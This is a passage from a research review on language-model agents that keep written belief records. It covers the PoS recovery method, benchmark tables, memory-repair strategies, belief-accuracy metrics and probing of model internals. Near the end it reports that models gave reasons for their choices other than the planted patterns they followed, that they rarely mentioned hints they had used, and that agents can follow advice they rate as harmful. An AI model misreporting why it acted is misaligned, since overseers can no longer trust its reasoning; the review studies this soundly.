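When H falls to the threshold, PoS tests for three patterns in order:

| Pattern | What happens to the record | In the mug example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It hardly changes from one step to the next | The robot keeps searching the same sink | Rule out the action that had no effect |
| Cycle | It returns to an earlier version every two to four steps | The robot alternates between the sink and the draining board | Break one of the repeated moves |
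| Drift | It changes, but not in the part about the active gap | The robot tidies the living room | Return to the active gap |

If no pattern fits, the agent receives a general prompt to recover. Otherwise PoS adds a second instruction based on which type of gap has persisted more. For an epistemic gap, the next action must produce evidence that distinguishes between the possible explanations. For an achievement gap, it must change something relevant to the task. Both instructions apply until H rises above 0.25.

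The test for the static pattern may label real changes as static when the record is large. PoS averages the differences in entities, states and relations, and treats anything up to 0.15 as no change. If the robot moves one cushion and the record has ten relations, the average difference is only about 0.06, so PoS would classify the tidying as static rather than drift.

A wrong belief can also lead to the wrong repair. As long as "mug in sink" is recorded as a fact, the robot has no epistemic gap about the mug's location, so PoS would lead it to change something when it needs to find out where the mug is. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that an agent that stores a single conclusion has no reason to test the alternatives. Recovery therefore depends on the Sentinel first removing the false entry and opening a gap in its place.

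PoS also keeps the same active gap during recovery. If the partner has broken the mug, no new search strategy will help, and the robot should drop the goal. Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment allows an agent to drop a goal in such a case, but PoS's recovery procedure does not.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, comparing it with an agent that read its full history and with four other ways of managing that history. PoS had the highest overall score on all four benchmarks with every model. The sizes of the gains and the reasons for them differ between tasks that require action and tasks that require diagnosis.

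#### Household and software tasks

ALFWorld is the only one of the four in which the agent moves around a simulated place and handles objects. In LOCA-Bench, the agent uses software tools for tasks such as arranging exams or updating an inventory. In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among the five other methods.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Best rival | PoS | PoS without checking | PoS without recovery |
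|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| ALFWorld, Kimi | 81.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 93.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| LOCA-Bench, Kimi | 69.7% | 70.9% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 69.5% |
| LOCA-Bench, GLM | 62.9% | 65.9% | 70.9% | 62.7% | 65.7% |

On ALFWorld's 134 tasks, PoS with Qwen completed 22 more than the best rival, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). It completed only three more with Kimi and two more with GLM. Most of Qwen's gain came from tasks that required the agent to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. Success on these tasks rose from 56% to 81%. On simple placing tasks, PoS only matched the best rival.

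The last two columns support checking and recovery more than they support keeping a record. With Kimi and GLM, PoS without checking did slightly worse than the full history on LOCA-Bench. With GLM, PoS without recovery also did slightly worse than the full history on ALFWorld. A strong model may therefore gain nothing from keeping a written record without checking it.

Wrong beliefs in ALFWorld come from the model's own reasoning, so the results don't show how well PoS would handle beliefs that are wrong because a camera system labeled a jar as a mug or a partner moved something.

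#### Diagnostic tasks

In RCA-100, the agent investigates a fault in a computer system and has to name the faulty component and the type of fault. In ClinDiag, it asks about a patient and names the illness.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Best rival | PoS | PoS without checking | PoS without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-100, Qwen | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| RCA-100, Kimi | 36.9% | 41.7% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
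| RCA-100, GLM | 32.0% | 40.8% | 49.5% | 47.6% | 42.7% |
| ClinDiag, Qwen | 38.9% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 42.4% |
| ClinDiag, Kimi | 49.2% | 51.8% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| ClinDiag, GLM | 46.9% | 46.9% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 48.5% |

In three comparisons, PoS solved 9 to 11 more of the 103 RCA-100 cases than the best rival. None of these gaps is statistically significant by itself (p between about 0.14 and 0.26), though all three are in the same direction. The paper's headline gain of 37.89% on this benchmark is relative to the rival's score, or 10.7 percentage points in absolute terms.

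On ClinDiag, checking changed results by at most 0.7 points, while recovery added 2.6 to 4.0 points. A patient's illness doesn't change during the interview, so the agent has few old facts to reconcile, but it can easily keep asking questions that don't narrow down the diagnosis. Static traps were the most common type there, at 78% of those detected. Drift was the most common on RCA-100 and LOCA-Bench, and cycles were the most common on ALFWorld.

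In one RCA-100 case, an agent using Kimi had identified a slow service but had not determined whether it was waiting for a database or overloaded internally. At step 22, PoS detected that the question was still open and the record was barely changing, and instructed the agent to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. The next three actions achieved little, but the agent then checked processor activity and went on to submit the correct diagnosis.

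#### Long contexts and token costs

LOCA-Bench varies the length of the environment description from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. PoS's success rate stayed broadly stable from 96,000 tokens upwards. At 256,000 tokens, PoS completed 8 to 12 more of the 75 tasks than the best rival, a lead of 11 to 16 percentage points. Those tasks are variations on only 15 originals, so they are weaker evidence than 75 unrelated tasks would be.

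Token use was measured only for RCA-100 with Qwen. An agent with the full history used an average of 356,000 tokens per case, while PoS used 1.8 million, about five times as many. Of these, writing beliefs took 697,000, the Sentinel took 822,000, and choosing actions took 281,000. Dropping the check saved 36% of the total but lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Dropping recovery saved 9% and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, so recovery used fewer tokens than the check per point of accuracy gained.

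All the methods had the same limit on actions, but not on tokens. Part of PoS's advantage may come from the extra reasoning tokens, and the experiments did not include a comparison method with the same token budget.

### Simpler repairs

A robot can correct many wrong beliefs without this machinery. Each of four simpler repairs catches some errors and misses others:

| Repair | Main cost | Errors it misses |
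|---|---|---|
| Look again | Time and travel | Mistakes the camera repeats, and anything not visible |
| Ask the partner | Interrupting someone | The partner's own false beliefs |
| Lower confidence with age | Needless checks of things that haven't moved | Recent changes, and fresh entries that were wrong from the start |
| Rebuild the record from the log | Storage and a long model call | Changes nobody observed, and errors in the log itself |

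#### Looking again

A second search is useful only if it wouldn't necessarily miss the object for the same reason as the first. The first empty search of the kitchen left a 23% chance that the mug was there. A second empty search would lower that to about 6% if it were independent of the first. But if the first search missed the mug because it was behind the kettle, another look from the same spot will miss it too, so the probability should stay near 23%.

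Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, found this problem on Spot, a four-legged robot. When the robot looked again from nearby, it often missed the object again. For some objects, the series of misses was identical whether the object was still there or the researchers had removed it. Their system counts repeated misses as one until the robot has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees. After one miss, the robot stops driving to the remembered place, but it keeps the entry and restores it if it sees the object again. In three test situations, a robot without a memory of its earlier failures chose to return to the old location each time, while one using their system explored elsewhere. Three situations are too few to show how much searching the method saves. The robot may also give up on an object that is still there.

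An agent can repair wrong beliefs by looking again, but choosing where to look is harder. In *SPARK* (Kurdydyk, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2026), a simulated flying robot built a record of outdoor scenes from two deliberately poor camera angles, then revisited the places where its record seemed doubtful. Its average score on questions about the scenes rose from 0.306 to 0.531. In a comparison using one of the angles, targeted visits raised the score by 0.154 and largely untargeted ones by 0.147, so most of the benefit came from better views rather than from targeting. With the other angle, the robot failed to flag 12 of the 60 regions it had recorded badly. Nothing moved between visits, so the robot could safely treat every discrepancy as an error in its record.

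#### Asking the partner

A camera cannot show whether the partner still wants the mug, but the agent can ask. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to limit the number of questions a programming agent asks. Before the agent acts, the system changes or removes one stored record at a time to see whether the planned action changes. It then verifies the records that affect the action, looking up facts itself and asking the developer only about intentions. On 150 tasks with a corrupted record, the agent acted correctly in 38.7% of cases without the system and 93.3% with it. Because the system chooses which records to verify by their effect on the action, it can also catch a false belief that the agent holds with full confidence.

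The timing of a question affects how hard it is to answer. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots, found that people reported less need to reconstruct what they had been doing when the robot asked during a task than when it asked afterwards, though the researchers call this result preliminary. It suggests asking "Did you leave the mug somewhere on purpose?" while the partner is still tidying, although an interruption is also most disruptive then.

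#### Lowering confidence with age

*Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into simulated kitchens, marks an object's entry as stale once the agent has not seen it for a fixed number of steps. The agent keeps the entry but relies on it less. This takes almost no computation, but the limit is the same for mugs and sofas, even though mugs are moved more often. The predictions in *PreSIST* depend on the object and its surroundings.

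The right rate balances the risk of deleting objects that are still there against the risk of keeping objects that have gone. *Which Objects Stay?* measures these two errors separately. Updating the memory in response to events can reduce both. The memory system in *WorldLines* (2026) marks a laptop's location as uncertain when someone enters its room out of the robot's sight. If nobody has been near the laptop, the entry can stay fresh regardless of its age. This method works only if the robot detects people coming and going.

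#### Rebuilding from the log

If the robot keeps every observation in a permanent log, it can discard a damaged record and compute a new one from the log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) builds whole agents this way and derives the graph from the log. A designer can then replay the log to any point and see what the agent believed then. At 50 tokens per step, rereading a log of 1,000 steps takes 50,000 tokens.

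Reading everything at once can also avoid errors that build up through repeated rewriting. In the puzzle experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 puzzles when it built its memory from them together, but only 53% after ten rounds of updating that memory one puzzle at a time. The paper's abstract says the model failed 54%, but the results show that it solved roughly that share.

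A log also preserves facts that correcting a record would erase. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which a resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. With a simple rule, the robot kept a list of every room where it had seen an object and tried the most recent one first. Its first choice was right 82% of the time, compared with 76% to 77% for language models that kept only written summaries and 85% for a model that read the full list of sightings. When the illness returned, the methods with the full list did better than during the first illness because they still had the old sick-day locations. The log took up less than 75 kilobytes a day.

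Rebuilding every belief is wasteful if only one log entry was wrong. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes removing the faulty memory and recomputing only the steps that depended on it, which requires the log to record those dependencies. A robot can recompute its beliefs this way but can't undo its movements, so if it has already put a jar on the dining table instead of the mug, the jar will still be there.

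Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what the record should contain in such a case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped software agents that had entered a wrong value, edited their histories and let another model continue. The model got 66% of the next few entries right when an added note named the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. It got 44% right when the history was rewritten so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, compared with 50% when the history was unedited. The robot's repaired record should therefore read "jar on dining table, placed there by mistake at step 40; mug still to be fetched", so that the robot can plan to take the jar away.

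## Measuring how accurate the written beliefs are

To measure how accurate an agent's record is, researchers have to compare its entries with the true state of the world, which a simulator can supply at every step. Task success is a poor measure of accuracy. A robot that wrongly believes the mug is in the bedroom wardrobe will still find it on the nightstand once it enters the bedroom, and the task will fail even with a perfect record if the mug slips out of the gripper.

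### Scoring the graph against the true state

Suppose 20 relations in the house matter to a task, and the robot's graph lists 18, of which 15 are right. Its precision, the share of its entries that are right, is 15/18, or 0.83. Its recall, the share of the true relations that it contains, is 15/20, or 0.75. Both figures are needed because a robot that recorded only one relation, and got it right, would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.05.

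A second robot also lists 18 relations and gets 17 right, for a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.85. But its one error is the location of the mug, so it drives to the wrong room to fetch it. The first robot's three errors concern an armchair, a lamp and a rug, so it can still fetch the mug. If the mug's location counts ten times and every other relation once, the total weight is 29, and recall is 24/29, or 0.83, for the first robot and 17/29, or 0.59, for the second.

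Researchers should set the weights before the run, based on how much an error in each belief would harm performance on the current task. If the partner asks for more light, for example, beliefs about the lamp should have more weight than beliefs about the mug.

A low score doesn't always mean that the robot updates its beliefs badly, since the partner may have moved things when the robot couldn't see. Researchers can also compare the record with what the robot's observations supported. A robot that does well on the second comparison but poorly on the first needs to look around more often, and a better update prompt won't help it much.

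Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, scored written beliefs at every step. Models explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects and, after each action, wrote a map of what they had seen. The score for positions was:

(K/N) × e^(−RMSE/L)

N is the number of objects in the scene and K the number on the map. RMSE measures the typical distance between the recorded and true positions, and L measures the scene's size. Omitted objects lower the first factor, K/N, and misplaced ones lower the second. A map with 9 of the 12 objects and an RMSE of one fifth of L scores 0.75 × 0.82, or about 0.61. The overall score averages this with how accurately the map records the directions between objects and the way each object faces.

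When models read their observations as text, the final maps scored 80% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they received images, the maps scored 32% and 52%. The researchers also checked whether entries for objects already seen became less accurate from one step to the next. Even with text, recorded positions did so in about a third of these checks. A score for the final map alone would not show when this happened.

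Given the true map, both models answered about 95% of questions about the rooms correctly. When GPT-5.2 had to explore the rooms itself, it answered 72% correctly with text and 46% with images.

### Ego2World's two graphs

The cooking simulator *Ego2World* is well suited to measuring belief accuracy because it keeps a graph of the kitchen's true state, which the agent never sees, separate from the agent's belief graph. The hidden graph determines which actions work and whether the agent has finished its task.

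The kitchens come from HD-EPIC, a collection of 41 hours of unscripted cooking videos with detailed annotations. A language model groups the annotated steps into operations, such as fetching an ingredient. After automatic checks and a review by a language model, a compiler turns the operations into rules with preconditions and effects. For example, slicing a cucumber requires a whole cucumber and a knife in the agent's hand, and changes the cucumber's state to "sliced". People checked 1,247 of the 8,306 rules. The full set covers 101 videos and 426 tasks.

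The agent receives a video frame of its current area taken at the start of the episode, a text description of what has changed there since, and a signal showing whether its last action worked. For each object, its belief graph records a source, a confidence and the step of the last observation.

After each action, the agent updates the graph in two passes:

1. **Observations.** It overwrites properties that have changed and adds new objects, with full confidence in both cases. If an object has disappeared from view, it lowers its confidence in the entry but keeps it, since the object may be somewhere else.
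2. **Feedback.** If the action failed, the agent corrects the belief that the failure contradicts and marks the correction as less than certain. If the action worked, it raises its confidence in every object involved to 1.

In the first pass, when an object disappears, the agent also updates the step at which the object was last observed. A mug that has just gone missing therefore looks recently observed, so the agent takes longer to treat its entry as stale. Separate fields for "last seen" and "last checked" would fix this.

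#### What the results show

The main comparison used 47 tasks. The table converts the reported success rates into counts.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Visual queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 43 | 0 |
| Language model with basic feedback | 44 | 0 |
| Same, plus visual queries and memory | 42 | 1,647 |
| Language model with detailed feedback | 39 | 0 |
| Same, plus visual queries | 43 | 3,028 |
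| Same, plus visual queries and memory | 42 | 1,496 |

With detailed feedback, memory halved the number of visual queries but did not help the agent complete more tasks. The paper also reports an agent without memory that completed only 32 of the 47 tasks, and attributes its lower score to the lack of memory. But the agents without memory in the table completed between 39 and 44, so that agent probably had other weaknesses.

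The paper also compares the memory agent with a language model that reacts to feedback without keeping a belief graph. According to the paper, both were tested on the same 92 tasks, and the memory agent succeeded on 89% and the other model on 64%. But the exact percentages fit 42 of 47 tasks for the memory agent and 59 of 92 for the other model, so the two were probably tested on different sets of tasks.

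In a smaller test, the form of memory made no statistically significant difference. Agents completed about 13 of 17 tasks with a graph alone, 14 with a history of actions alone and 15 with both. Memory reduced visual queries more clearly when agents did several tasks in a row without a reset. In that setting, agents with memory made about 3.5 queries per task, compared with 8.0 for agents without it.

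None of the paper's eight metrics compares the belief graph with the hidden graph. The closest one measures how many of the correct changes to the kitchen the agent's actions would make, so it tests the actions rather than the beliefs. Its values are also hard to interpret, because what appears to be the same memory agent gets 0.35 in one table and 0.93 in another, even though four other scores are identical.

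One published example shows what a direct comparison would add. An agent moved a kettle from a cabinet to the sink, and its belief graph correctly recorded the new location. But the agent based its next plan on an older memory entry and returned to the cabinet, where its action failed. Researchers who saw only the failure might have blamed the graph. Scoring the graph would have shown that the kettle's recorded location was correct and that the agent had not used it.

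### Scoring beliefs about other people

A simulator can show where a mug is but not what a human partner believes, so Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) asked the players directly in *MindCraft*. Pairs of people played 100 games in Minecraft in which each player had only part of the recipe for a joint product and, in most games, different tools from their partner. Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered matching questions. For example, one player said what they were making, and the other said what they thought their partner was making.

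Throughout the game, the pairs agreed around 80% of the time about which materials they had already made. Their agreement about a partner's current task averaged around 12% at the start and rose to over 60% by the end. Two players can share a false belief, so agreement does not show that a belief is accurate. It is still the right test for a partner model, which should match the partner's beliefs even when they are false.

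Bara and colleagues also trained small neural networks to take one player's place and predict the other's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scores were 0.54 for completed tasks, 0.49 for the partner's knowledge and 0.085 for the partner's current task, a question with 21 possible answers. These networks predate today's language models, so the paired questions are now more useful than the scores. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) later used the same platform to study how partners work out a complete plan.

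#### What another agent is carrying

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also used Minecraft, with teams of three AI agents, and checked answers against the game's inventory. In 1,050 of the 1,225 multiple-choice questions, a model had to play one agent and say what that agent or a teammate was carrying. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

| | Own items | Teammates' items | Overall |
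|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 70.3% | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| Average of six models, reasoning step by step | 54.6% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

The people answered a sample of the questions, while the models answered all of them. The other 175 questions came with a video of the whole task and were about the agents' goals and actions. People scored 93.3% on these, and the best model scored 82.9%.

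Many of the models' errors were failures to update. In one case, an agent had 12 planks and used four to make a table, but the model still counted 12. In another, an agent set out to collect three logs and found two, but the model recorded three. This is like recording "tray on table" in the mug example as soon as the robot decides to put the tray there. An ordinary program could avoid both errors by changing the inventory only when the game confirms a result.

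The inventory questions test beliefs about physical facts more than beliefs about minds. If a teammate picks up a log out of the agent's sight, the correct answer includes the log, even though the agent has no way of knowing that. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

#### From perception to action

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 590 scenarios in simulated homes. In 390 of them, the agent has to correct a person's false belief, and in the other 200 it has to infer an unstated goal and help. In one scenario, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The agent should write that Alice thinks the apple is on the table, then fetch it from the fridge for her.

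Each answer has six parts. For the first five, the table shows how similar in meaning the model's text is to a reference answer. For the sixth, it shows the percentage of reference actions that the model reproduced. The trained model has seven billion parameters and was trained on 80% of the scenarios.

| Part | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | not reported | 48.4 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
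| Belief | 61.8 | 39.5 | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| Desire | 53.7 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 45.8 |
| Intention | 52.9 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 42.6 |
| Decision | 56.7 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 47.1 |
| Action | 26.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 15.4% |

The scores drop sharply at the last step, but even people reproduced only about a quarter of the reference actions. Many of their other answers may have been sensible alternatives, which this metric counts as wrong. The paper's "success rate" also measures overlap with the reference actions, not whether Alice would get her apple.

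Text similarity is a particularly weak test of belief. "Alice thinks the apple is on the table" and "Alice thinks the apple is in the fridge" differ by only a few words but lead to opposite conclusions. On a second similarity measure, the trained model scored higher than people on belief, 49.1 to 47.7, perhaps because it had learned the annotators' phrasing. A better test would split each answer into separate claims, such as ⟨apple, IN, fridge⟩, and check them against the simulator and the script.

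Writing out the earlier parts helped GPT-4o slightly. It reproduced 2.9% of the reference actions this way, compared with 0.8% when it went straight to the decision and action and 0.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. All three rates are too low for a useful assistant.

### Is a written belief the model's own?

An accurate record may still not reflect what the language model takes to be true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that belief requires internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. On their account, a representation must, among other things, carry information about the world and help cause behaviour. They argue that language models have internal representations, but find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive.

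A belief graph can meet both conditions. The entry "mug in bedroom" functions as a belief if it usually appears when the mug is there, disappears when the robot sees that the mug isn't there, and sends the robot to the bedroom when someone wants the mug. The case is strongest for designs such as ABBEL, where past observations can affect the next action only through the record. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the world model of an agent that consults an external map as a property of the whole system rather than of the language model alone.

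An agent may not use its written record of beliefs when it chooses actions. If its prompt also contains its full history, it could choose actions from the history and write beliefs to match. van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which the correct answer always came first in the examples. Models followed this pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. In another experiment, models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Removing, freezing or corrupting the record can show whether it affects the agent's actions.

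Text can affect an agent's actions without being a belief. Agents can follow advice that they rate as harmful, so a model might follow the instruction "go to the bedroom" while its internal state still represents the mug as being in the kitchen. Testing for this mismatch requires evidence from inside the model.

#### Reading and changing internal states

A probe is a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The yes-or-no belief questions described earlier use the model's output instead. In the best-known example of probing, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

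This alone does not prove that the model keeps track of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. The researchers also changed the activations to alter a piece on the internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using the internal board.

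Similar experiments have examined how models represent other people's beliefs. In one described by van Duijn and colleagues, probes on two seven-billion-parameter models could separately decode what a character believed and what was true in the story. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers. In other work, the internal representations of a character's beliefs varied with small changes to the prompt, even ones that should not have mattered.

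A fact that a probe can recover from a model may still not belong to a consistent picture of the world. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets, and its performance collapsed when they introduced detours. A program can check a written graph for contradictions, so the graph can be consistent even when the model's internal picture is not.

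#### Asking the model

Asking a model what it believes is easy, but its answer is weak evidence about its internal state. Van Duijn and colleagues find mixed results on whether models have privileged access to their own workings. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests some access. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

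In another experiment, researchers added an activation pattern associated with writing in capital letters and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, it described something loud or intense. Because the researchers had caused the change, they could check the model's report against it. They have no such check when a robot says it believes the mug is in the bedroom.

For a household robot, the most informative test would compare its written beliefs, its activations and its actions. Researchers could move the mug in the robot's view, check whether the written entry and the probe's reading both change, and then alter the activations to see whether the robot drives to a different room. This test needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their leading models. van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that has altered an agent's internal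 representation of a partner's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi.
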